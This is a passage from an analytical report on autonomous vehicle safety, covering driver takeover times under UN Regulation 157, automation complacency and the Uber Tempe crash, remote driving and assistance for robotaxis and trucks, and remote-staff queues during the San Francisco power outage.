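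Nobody has directly tested the surveyed, rule-based approach on anything like this scale. Starsky's single unmanned trip on the Florida Turnpike is far too little driving to be a test. Aurora has many more highway miles, but it designed its trucks to drive through roadworks, so those miles do not test this approach either. On the available evidence, a surveyed route with good notices would probably have prevented the six April entries and perhaps many of the others, but not the encounter with the police.

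### What this means for the three designs

The incidents weaken the case for Starsky's short list of tasks more than the case for its choice of road. A truck that keeps its lane and adjusts its speed perfectly will still follow the surveyed lane into the cones. The list also needs to include recognising that a lane has closed, which is harder to test than drift from the centre of a lane. A remote driver might notice the closure on the video, but only if they are watching at the time.

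A driverless truck designed to handle roadworks can still slow down, find the temporary lane and continue if it recognises a closure late. A truck whose operating domain excludes roadworks has to stop, perhaps where the crew is occupying the shoulder. This favours Aurora's approach, provided that Aurora can prove that its trucks can handle roadworks. Waymo's cars also did all of their own driving inside a bounded area, so this design alone does not guarantee that ability.

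Waymo's long experience on streets did not carry over well enough to freeways, which is a problem for supporters of a general learned driver. They can answer that the cars had far fewer freeway miles to learn from, and that every entry into a closed lane supplies another training example. They may eventually prove right, but cars entered closed lanes again after the software update in June, and a regulator has to decide what to allow in the meantime.

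### Stopping as a hazard of its own

In all three designs, a vehicle that can't continue stops on or beside a fast road. American rules require the driver of a stopped commercial truck to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within 10 minutes. On a divided highway, the driver must place them about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck, which is impossible if nobody is on board.

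In October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, granted a five-year exemption that lets companies running Level 4 trucks use warning beacons mounted on the cab when a truck stops on a highway shoulder. The Truck Safety Coalition called the exemption a "hall pass". Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, told Land Line, which his association publishes, that relaxing safety standards for the industry "should alarm all highway users". He also accused the industry of fighting "even minimal transparency and accountability".

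Truckers have an interest in the outcome because driverless trucks compete with them for work, but the objection should still be answered on its merits. Federal law allows such an exemption only if the agency expects it to be at least as safe as the rule it replaces. So when the agency granted the exemption, it judged that a beacon warns other drivers at least as well as triangles do.

That judgement is plausible for a straight road. A beacon can start flashing as soon as the truck begins to slow, while triangles may take 10 minutes to set out and require somebody to walk along the edge of the highway. On a bend or beyond the crest of a hill, triangles have an advantage because an approaching driver may see them before the truck comes into view. The furthest triangle is about 61 metres behind the truck. A driver who needs 120 metres to stop has to see it at least 59 metres before reaching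 it, so even the old rule gave limited protection.

Neither device makes it safe to stop in a live lane, and Land Line describes the exemption as applying to the shoulder. If a truck recognises a closure too late to reach a shoulder, drivers behind it must still rely only on its lights and their own brakes to avoid a collision.

Unplanned stops will also become more common as fleets grow. Land Line reported that Aurora plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030. If each truck drove 150,000 miles a year and made an unplanned stop every 50,000 miles, 200 trucks would stop 600 times a year, and 30,000 trucks would stop 90,000 times a year, or about 250 times a day. A small difference in how well a beacon works would then affect many more people.

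## Whether a driver in the car can take over in time

A person in the driver's seat can steer around a broken-down van or follow a police officer's signals, so the automated car doesn't have to stop on a fast road. Car makers rely on this person at both Level 2, where the driver has to watch the road constantly, and Level 3, where the driver may look away until the car issues a transition demand.

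The safety case for a Level 2 car assumes that the driver is always watching and will correct any mistake without a warning. A Level 3 safety case assumes that the car will recognise every situation it can't handle, early enough for the driver to respond. If the car fails to detect a strip of tyre in its lane, a Level 2 driver should see it, but a Level 3 driver may be reading, and the car won't issue a transition demand for an object it hasn't detected. A Level 3 driver therefore gives almost no protection against failures that the car misses.

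### UN Regulation 157, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving systems that keep a vehicle in its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot are such systems. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation. An earlier version covered only passenger cars, but the 2023 text also covers trucks and buses.

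The driver can switch the system on only while belted in the driver's seat and available to take over. The road must prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The weather must be suitable, the system must have passed its self-check, and a recorder must be logging whether the driver or the system is in control. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system normally has to issue a transition demand immediately.

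The original regulation, in force from January 2021, limited the speed to 60 km/h. In June 2022 the UN forum for vehicle regulations agreed to raise the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), and the change took effect in January 2023. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an automatic stop, so that it has some chance of reaching the shoulder.

For a planned event such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the transition demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before it starts this stop, and it should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and 165 metres while braking, so it must issue the demand at least 525 metres before the event, compared with 200 metres at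 60 km/h.

For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car issues the demand to take over as soon as it detects the problem. It keeps driving while it waits and switches off any film playing on its screens. Within 4 seconds, the warning must become stronger and include a vibration or similar signal. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system checks that they are attentive, for example that they are looking at the road, before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its current lane.

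The car must also monitor the driver between demands. It looks for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and it needs at least two kinds of sign within the past 30 seconds. For a driver who faints at 130 km/h, the slowest sequence with a 10-second transition demand would be:

| Time since the last signs | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | The car warns the driver | 1,080 m |
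| 45 seconds | The car issues a transition demand | 1,630 m |
| 49 seconds | The warning becomes stronger | 1,770 m |
| 55 seconds | The car begins to stop | 1,990 m |
| 64 seconds | The car is stationary | 2,150 m |

For about a minute, the car has to drive safely with nobody able to help.

A collision may also come before the 10 seconds are up. A car at 130 km/h that first detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead will reach it in 5.5 seconds. The regulation therefore requires the system to stop the car by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which the system operates. The requirement for pedestrians is weaker. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a clearly visible person who crosses at walking pace. Above that speed, it needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". A driver who has been reading can't be relied on to prevent a collision, because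 the car may reach the pedestrian before the driver has understood the warning.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Five studies used a real car, and almost all the others used driving simulators. The 520 mean takeover times reported in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

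Zhang and colleagues also compared different conditions within the same experiments. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. In a few studies, closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, and drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a warning with sound than to a purely visual one. Drivers took over a full second faster the second time. This practice effect matters because an owner who gets one transition demand a month may respond more like a first-time participant than a practised one.

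Drivers may be able to take over faster than the longest times suggest. The average of almost 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which the participants had no reason to hurry. In urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers that were not urgent. They pointed out that most experiments had concentrated on emergencies, although planned motorway exits are more frequent. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with and without a second task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and their responses were slower and more varied with the second task. The slowest driver may have been in no hurry, but a car can't easily distinguish a relaxed driver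 from one who hasn't noticed the warning. Under Regulation 157, the car could already be stopping by 25.7 seconds.

Averages don't show these slow responses. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that individuals may take much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions come from the outliers. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, as a log-normal curve does. If takeover times followed that curve, with an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, about 1 driver in 90 would need more than 10 seconds. Under a symmetrical bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, only about 1 in 4,300 would. At the log-normal rate, 10,000 cars that each issued one takeover demand a day would start about 110 automatic stops a day.

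Some cars give far less warning than these drivers need. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests in which two real cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who waited for the request would almost certainly take over too late, so such a car needs a driver who is already watching.

### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

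Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two common definitions. Some count the takeover as complete when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition because drivers seem to put their hands on the wheel almost by reflex, in about the same time whatever the situation.

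Even a deliberate input may be a mistake. For example, a driver might look up from a phone, grab the wheel after 2 seconds and steer left after 3 to avoid a stationary van. If they haven't checked the mirror, they may hit an overtaking car. An experiment that measured only takeover time would record a 3-second response, which is close to the average, and miss the mistake.

The driver also has to resolve the problem that prompted the takeover demand and then return to normal driving. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) describes an earlier study in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to prevent a collision. Other researchers found that drivers could hardly regain stable control in some situations, and recommended that the car stop without asking the driver to take over.

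More time generally helps, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review that considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. Regulation 157's minimum matches the longer estimate but leaves little room for slow drivers. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed period can suit everyone, and propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. They also warn that drivers may treat a request that comes too early as a false alarm. Their approach is promising, but it would require evidence that the car can predict slow responses.

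### Why people stop watching

A Level 2 driver doesn't have to switch back from another task, such as reading, but must stay alert while the car does nearly everything. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, including the hardest situations. Operators then get too little practice to stay skilled at handling them. Designers also expect operators to monitor the machine, but even a motivated person can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens.

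The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed later research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers had found the same loss of attention, which they call automation complacency, in air traffic control, aviation and other fields. People were worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely failed.

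Better software can, in principle, make the combination of car and driver less safe. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and an alert driver misses one mistake in 1,000. The car then crashes about once every 100,000 miles. Engineers improve the software until it makes a mistake only every 1,000 miles, but the driver, now used to a car that seems reliable, misses one in 50. The car now crashes every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. If the driver missed only one mistake in 200, crashes would instead be half as frequent as before the improvement. A developer therefore has to test the software and the driver together, for long enough that the driver gets bored.

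### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
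| 5.6 | The car detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The car recognised that a collision was imminent and held back its brakes |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict her path. It also made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk. When it finally recognised the danger, it suppressed braking for a second to rule out a false alarm and to let the operator take control. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

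The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It banned phone use but rarely checked the video from its cameras, though its occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the ban in less than a year.

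The operator chose to stream a show, so the crash is not a clear example of a conscientious person losing attention. The NTSB nevertheless called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash can't show how often supervisors fail, but the 18 other cases make it hard to dismiss her as a rare exception. The design also made her lapse more dangerous, because the car delayed its own braking to give her a chance to act.

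### Monitoring, longer warnings and lower speeds

Supporters of human fallback can reply that Uber supervised its operators badly and that better supervision is possible. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift. If an operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour and stopped suppressing emergency braking. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the monitoring began to address the oversight failures.

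A car maker can install a similar camera, but it can't put a second person in a customer's car or dismiss a customer who watches films. At Level 2, the camera can show that the driver's eyes are on the road, but not that the driver has noticed the brake lights ahead. At Level 3, blinking and head movements are evidence that the driver is awake, but they don't rule out that the driver is absorbed in a film.

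Longer warnings are most useful when the car can predict that the driver will need to take over. It can announce the end of the motorway a minute ahead, but it can't give that much warning of a load falling off the truck in front. Lower speeds help in both cases. In the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, a car covers 45 metres at 60 km/h and 98 metres at 130 km/h. The original 60 km/h limit in Regulation 157 therefore made the safety case considerably easier, but it restricted the system mostly to traffic jams.

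A Level 3 car under Regulation 157 doesn't need every driver to respond, because it stops automatically if, for example, the driver falls asleep. Evidence that 1 driver in 90 misses the 10-second limit would therefore be much less alarming than if each miss meant a crash.

### What the driver still adds

An automatic stop carries its own risk, especially in a live lane. Let *s* be the chance that such a stop leads to a crash, *q* the chance that a human takeover does, and *p* the share of transition demands that the driver misses. If the car always stops by itself, the risk for each demand is *s*. If it asks the driver first, the risk is:

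p × s + (1 − p) × q

This is lower than *s* only if *q* is lower than *s*, so the driver improves safety only if taking over is less dangerous than stopping, however many drivers respond. Suppose one stop in 10,000 leads to a crash and drivers miss one demand in 90. Asking the driver then cuts the risk by almost four-fifths if one takeover in 50,000 leads to a crash, but roughly doubles it if one in 5,000 does.

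The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show which case is more realistic, because it measured how quickly drivers took over and not how well they drove afterwards. Which one is more realistic probably depends on the situation. On a clear road with a minute's notice, a driver who takes the wheel before the motorway ends is likely to be safer than a car that stops in its lane. But when a van brakes hard 60 metres ahead, the car should brake by itself.

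A driver can also help when a serious fault prevents the car from stopping properly. Under Regulation 157, the system may no longer meet its requirements after such a fault, but it must still aim for a safe handover. If the automated steering fails but the steering wheel still works, a driver may be able to bring the car to the shoulder. Aurora needs a second steering system to provide the same protection without a person. But a driver cannot take over in time if the steering fails in a bend and the car leaves the road in 2 seconds.

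After the car has stopped, the driver can set out warning triangles, explain the situation to the police and drive the car away. The driver has minutes to respond, so even someone who was absorbed in a film can do these tasks.

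## Whether a remote human can handle the exceptions

When a driverless vehicle stops at a police roadblock, nobody aboard can talk to the officers or drive it away. Operators therefore employ people who help over a data link. Starsky's remote staff could steer its trucks, while Aurora's can only give advice. A remote driver can get a vehicle past a problem that its software can't handle, but needs a fast and reliable link. Giving advice works over a slower link, but the vehicle has to carry out the advice itself.

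### Driving and advising

Researchers have used the same terms for different kinds of remote work. To settle the vocabulary, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides driving into sensing, planning and acting. If the vehicle uses the remote person's input only to sense or plan, the person is giving remote assistance. If the input goes directly to the controllers or to the steering, throttle and brakes, the person is driving.

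If a car stops because it has mistaken a shadow for an object, a remote assistant can tell it that the shadow is harmless or draw a path around it. The car still controls its own steering and speed, and can still brake for a cyclist. A remote driver steers the car directly, so turning a wheel at the desk turns the car's front wheels. The equipment alone doesn't determine whether someone is assisting or driving. Shi and colleagues point out that an assistant could also respond with a steering wheel, if the car treated the movement only as a sign that the road ahead was clear.

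The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance determines who has to avoid a collision. A remote driver must watch the road throughout, whereas a vehicle with remote assistance avoids collisions itself as long as it stays inside its operating domain. But if an assistant tells a car to cross an area where the car has detected an object, the car may ignore a real object. Shi and colleagues treat that as driving outside the domain, where the car can't avoid collisions reliably and the assistant has to keep watching. The safety case therefore has to account for human error even if the developer calls its remote staff assistants.

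### Delay, a limited view and a late arrival

Remote driving adds a delay because video has to reach the driver and commands have to return to the vehicle. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the industry's remote staff by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, lists these delays as 300 milliseconds and 80 milliseconds for the robotaxi developer Motional. Motional's remote staff don't drive, but if someone used the same link to drive a truck at 29 metres per second (65 miles per hour), the truck would travel 11 metres during the combined delay. If the driver took 1 second to react and the truck braked at 4 metres per second squared, it would need 145 metres to stop, compared with 134 metres with a driver in the cab.

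Those 11 metres make little difference when the driver brakes for a distant queue, but they matter more in steering, because every correction responds to a position that the truck has already left. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay can also change during a drive. May Mobility, another developer, reported that its delay was usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but reached 500 in the worst case. At 10 miles per hour, a vehicle travels only 2.2 metres in half a second, so a low speed limit removes much of the problem.

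Remote drivers also sense less than a person in the vehicle, because they depend on cameras and can't feel the vehicle slide or the road surface change. An assistant has the same limited view and usually joins after the problem has begun. If a car stops behind a school bus and asks for help, the assistant may see a stationary bus without knowing that a child has just stepped off the far side. If the reply takes five seconds, a child walking at 1.4 metres per second will have moved 7 metres by the time it arrives. Transmission takes only a fraction of a second, and the assistant needs most of the remaining time to understand the picture and respond.

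### Remote drivers in Las Vegas

Most research on remote driving has used simulators or closed tracks, often with untrained participants. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) instead studied 14 trained drivers on public streets in Las Vegas. The drivers worked for Vay, which rents out cars that its staff can drive remotely. Each had three screens, a steering wheel and pedals, and heard the traffic through microphones on the car.

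The remote drivers covered 24,221.5 kilometres between August 2023 and October 2024, in daylight and dry weather, on streets with limits of up to 35 miles per hour. In some sessions a safety driver sat in the car, and in others the car was empty. The researchers counted harsh events, such as braking harder than 2.5 metres per second squared. These generally became less frequent over a driver's first 600 kilometres, although some types increased slightly between 800 and 1,000 kilometres. Average speed improved mostly in the first 300 kilometres and settled at 21 to 25 km/h after about 400 kilometres.

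All the drivers had held a licence for years and had completed Vay's training, yet they kept improving for hundreds of kilometres. This is a problem for a company that wants remote drivers only for exceptions. If each exception takes 500 metres of driving and a driver handles 10 a day, that driver would need 120 working days to cover 600 kilometres.

The study also compared drivers trained for a particular set of streets with drivers without that training. The trained drivers went about 110 kilometres between sharp left steering movements, and the others went about 19. But the trained group drove the same 9 kilometres of street about 200 times, while the others drove on a network of 1,767 kilometres. Knowing the road, or having an easier road, could explain much of the difference. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that traffic and road design may have affected the result. Still, it gives modest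 support to Starsky's plan for remote drivers to use the same few exits repeatedly.

The study gives no crash rate and doesn't compare the remote drivers with people driving from inside the car. It also provides little evidence about exceptions, because Vay's staff were already driving the car and did not have to take over from software in difficulty. Vay supported the research, and two of its three authors worked there. The study is good evidence that trained people can drive remotely on slow city streets and get better at it, but it is no evidence that they can take over a truck at 65 miles per hour.

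### Which exceptions suit a driver

Hans and Walter (2025) argue in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that developers choose remote assistance largely because it is easier to build, when they should start with the operating domain. For a Level 4 truck that travels mainly on highways between freight terminals, they ask who could help it in each situation.

| Situation | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
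|---|---|---|
| Several miles without lane markings | Can drive the whole stretch | Can help only at single points |
| Roadworks or a crash scene | Can take over before the truck stops | Can suggest a path once it has stopped |
| Toll or weigh station | Can follow the staff's instructions | Can do the same with simpler equipment |
| A vehicle suddenly in the way | Usually has too little time | Has too little time |
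| Fog, heavy rain or snow | Can sometimes make sense of a poor picture | Can plan another route in advance |
| Weak mobile coverage | May lose control | Can tolerate gaps and delays |

Neither a remote driver nor a remote assistant can replace the truck's own ability to avoid other vehicles. The remote driver's main advantage is in roadworks, but it depends on taking over while the truck is moving, and Hans and Walter do not settle when that is safe. They also assume that an assistant needs the vehicle to be stationary, although Waymo's cars can keep driving while they wait for an answer. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no measurements, and Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving. The paper's table of strengths is still useful to a developer because it shows that narrowing the domain can change which kind of helper is needed. For example, a truck kept away from roadworks has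 much less reason to have a remote driver.

### When the link fails

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses roadworks to illustrate a problem with relying on a remote operator to extend the operating domain. An automated vehicle reaches roadworks it can't handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it between the barriers. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator loses control, leaving only the software that couldn't handle the roadworks in the first place.

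A second mobile network reduces the number of connection failures, but the developer doesn't control the masts or how many other people are using them. When the connection fails, the developer has a fallback if the software can reliably bring the vehicle to a safe stop in roadworks. Otherwise, the vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

Brettin and colleagues therefore propose that people should operate a vehicle remotely only where it can reach a minimal risk condition without the remote connection. A separate onboard system, built only for that purpose, could stop the vehicle. Under this rule, which covers both remote driving and remote assistance, the developer doesn't have to prove that the connection will almost never fail. For example, a fleet that uses remote driving for 100 hours a day and loses the connection once every 1,000 hours would have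 a failure every 10 days, which may be acceptable if each one ends in a safe stop.

Stopping is easier for a system than driving through the roadworks. At 8 metres per second (29 km/h), a vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 12 metres of clear road. Other researchers have proposed keeping such a corridor free at all times, but this doesn't prevent the vehicle from being hit from behind. Some of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car braking in a straight line on a city street with another car following, and judged this fallback unsafe. A British guide, BSI Flex 1886, also describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

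The rule's drawback is that it limits where a remote person can take the vehicle, because each extension of the domain requires evidence that the vehicle can stop safely there by itself. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and it offers a concept and a worked example but no tests of a real vehicle. Even without tests, its argument counts against a safety case that relies on the remote driver to handle every exit from the domain.

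### What the companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. Waymo wrote in a letter of 17 February that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines.

A Waymo car sends a request to a human agent when more information might help, sometimes even though it could proceed safely. Agents don't watch the cars for problems. An agent may check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving or waits safely, and Waymo claims that the car resolves a vast majority of requests before anyone answers. The car can also reject the advice. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about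 to enter it.

Waymo has never used remote driving, according to the letter. Specially trained staff in the United States have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering held at fixed angles. They had used it only in training. Under the definitions of Shi and colleagues, this would count as assistance if the car's planner processed the prompt, and as driving if the prompt went straight to the steering and throttle. At that speed, the car would travel only 27 centimetres during a delay of 0.3 seconds.

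Tesla allows staff to drive a car remotely as a last resort, to move it from a dangerous position without waiting for somebody to reach it. According to the company's letter of 26 March, staff may take control only when the car is moving at no more than 2 miles per hour, and may then drive it at up to 10. They can also move a car a short distance forwards or backwards. The speed limit makes these manoeuvres far easier to defend than motorway driving, but it also means that staff could not drive a car along a motorway with broken lane markings.

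Aurora confirmed that its staff can only advise its trucks. Interiano (2026) added in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that outsiders can't drive a truck through the remote link either, because it accepts no steering, braking or acceleration commands. Aurora gave no figures for how often a truck has to pull over because nobody answers.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, calls its remote staff tacticians. It told Markey that if their view of the scene was out of date, the robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Zoox's worst delay was 333 milliseconds.

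All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help, but Waymo's other figures limit how much help each trip could receive on average. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Divided among the 400,000 weekly trips that Waymo reported, that is an average of at most 106 seconds per trip, even if the agents are never idle. This is too little time for people to be secretly driving the cars for most of their journeys, but it is compatible with either one brief check per trip or several.

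### Bad advice and the lawmakers' objections

The most important missing fact is the frequency of requests. To check a developer's claim that its vehicles rarely need people, a reviewer needs the number of requests per mile and the share of requests in which the answer changed what the vehicle did. Waymo replied that the raw number is not material to how well its system drives, because many requests are only precautions. That is a fair objection to using the number as a measure of driving skill, but the number is still relevant to whether there are enough agents and how much the safety case relies on their judgement.

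Markey and the Republican representative Buddy Carter also objected to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported. Markey argued that distance increases delay and that foreign laws may weaken data protection. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. The extra 100 milliseconds would matter to a remote driver but adds little when an agent takes several seconds to answer. Markey acknowledges in his report that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

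His objection about driving licences is stronger. Waymo's agents abroad hold a local licence, not an American one. Even with a fast connection, an agent can misjudge an American school bus because they lack the relevant knowledge. Waymo could address this objection by testing the agents on American road rules and publishing the results, without relocating anyone.

The most serious objection is that a vehicle might follow dangerous advice from a remote agent. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore such advice, but Markey's report describes an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The report does not establish whether the agent held an American licence or saw an outdated picture.

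This failure is hard to eliminate because useful advice sometimes has to contradict the vehicle's perception. If a car misclassifies a shadow as an object and rejects any suggestion to drive over it, the agent can't help. If it accepts the suggestion, it may also accept one to drive over a real object. The car can independently check for some of the agent's mistakes, such as a path that crosses a moving cyclist. But when it requests help because it can't detect whether a bus's lights are flashing, it has no way to check the answer. The safety case should then include the agent's error rate, just as it would a sensor's.

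Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Senator Edward J. Markey had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations. His office also announced legislation on delay, staff location and qualifications, and reporting. No federal standard covered any of these, although California has set some standards for remote staff.

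### Why advice could not have helped in the Cruise crash

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote in November 2023 that remote staff were assisting the company's cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time on average. This was Cruise's own estimate for busy cities, but it gave outsiders more information than the seven companies later gave Markey. Even at that low rate, a fleet of 3,000 cars would keep 60 to 120 people busy at any moment.

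The Cruise crash of October 2023, in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, happened too quickly for a remote assistant to help. At an assumed 2 metres per second, the car would have covered that distance in 3 seconds. In that time, an assistant would have had to open the video, realise that someone was under the car and send an instruction. An assistant could have helped only if the car had stayed where it first stopped and requested advice before moving. The software therefore has to detect that moving may be dangerous, even when it can't identify the reason.

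### When every vehicle asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to congestion on already overloaded streets. Police were directing traffic, and the city's emergency department had advised residents to stay home.

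This is Waymo's own account, and it doesn't include the number of requests or the longest wait, but it is an unusually clear example of the weakness in a shared human fallback. The trouble came from the number of requests, since most of the cars could handle a dark traffic light and a single request would have been easy to answer.

An assumed workload illustrates how waits grow when requests arrive together. If 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they clear 140 a minute. With 1,000 requests at once, the last car waits about seven minutes, and the average wait is about three and a half. If the same requests were spread evenly over an hour, they would occupy only eight or nine agents at a time, and hardly any car would wait.

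The real queue could be longer. Some of the 70 agents may be helping cars in other cities, and not all have the training for every request. New requests also keep arriving, and if 200 came in every minute, the queue would grow by 60 a minute. After 20 minutes, a car joining it would wait more than eight minutes. A car stopped while it waits can also block another, which may then need help too.

A developer who treats requests for help as independent will underestimate the chance that they overwhelm the staff. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs help for 30 seconds once an hour, at unrelated times. On average, 25 of them need help at any moment, and the chance that more than 70 do, too many for a staff of 70, is less than one in a trillion. But a city-wide power cut makes many cars need help at once, so the chance of overwhelming the staff is about the same as the chance of a power cut. A developer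 makes the same mistake by treating two steering systems as independent when they share a power cable.

Restricting the operating domain can make simultaneous requests for help more likely. If every truck on a route has to leave its domain when it rains, one band of rain can force them all to leave at once. Suppose 100 trucks need a remote driver at once to take them off the highway, each drive takes 10 minutes, and 10 drivers are on duty. The last 10 trucks will wait an hour and a half for a driver. Remote driving is especially vulnerable to such surges because a driver has to stay with one truck until it is parked, whereas a remote assistant may answer a request in seconds. The rain may also lengthen each drive by slowing traffic.

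### Keeping the queue short and the wait safe

During the power cut, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo also began an update to give the cars more information about regional outages. A car with information about a district-wide outage has less reason to request help at each dark traffic light. One person could also confirm the outage for every car in the area, replacing 1,000 requests with one decision. This saves time but applies any mistake to all of those cars, so it suits a fact such as "the power is out" better than a judgement such as "it is safe to cross".

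The order in which remote staff answer cars' requests for help can matter as much as how quickly they answer. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut, and that staff might have to free particular cars first. If the car at the front of a blocked line is fortieth in the queue for help, answering the 39 requests ahead of it may not get any car moving. The dispatching software therefore has to treat the cars as one system.

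Hiring more agents is the simplest remedy, but if each request takes 30 seconds, clearing 1,000 within a minute would require 500 agents, and most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A company could instead limit the number of vehicles in an area to what its staff can handle when requests surge, or recall trucks before the rain arrives, while there is still time to park them one after another.

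Even with these measures, a vehicle still has to be safe while no remote human answers. A developer can test this by simulating a power cut or a storm with no remote staff available, then recording where every vehicle stops, how long it waits and what it blocks. If 100 trucks on one highway have to pull onto the shoulder within the same few minutes, the test also has to show that the shoulder has room for them.

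## Whether simpler driving software is easier to verify

When no human can respond in time, safety depends on the vehicle's own software. Starsky kept its driving software simple, and engineers can verify a short set of rules more thoroughly than a neural network, as supporters of that choice expect. But the truck applies those rules to the output of its perception software, which developers usually build from neural networks.

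### What "verified" can mean

Engineers who call software verified may have proved something about it, tested every possible input, or traced each requirement to a test that the software passed.

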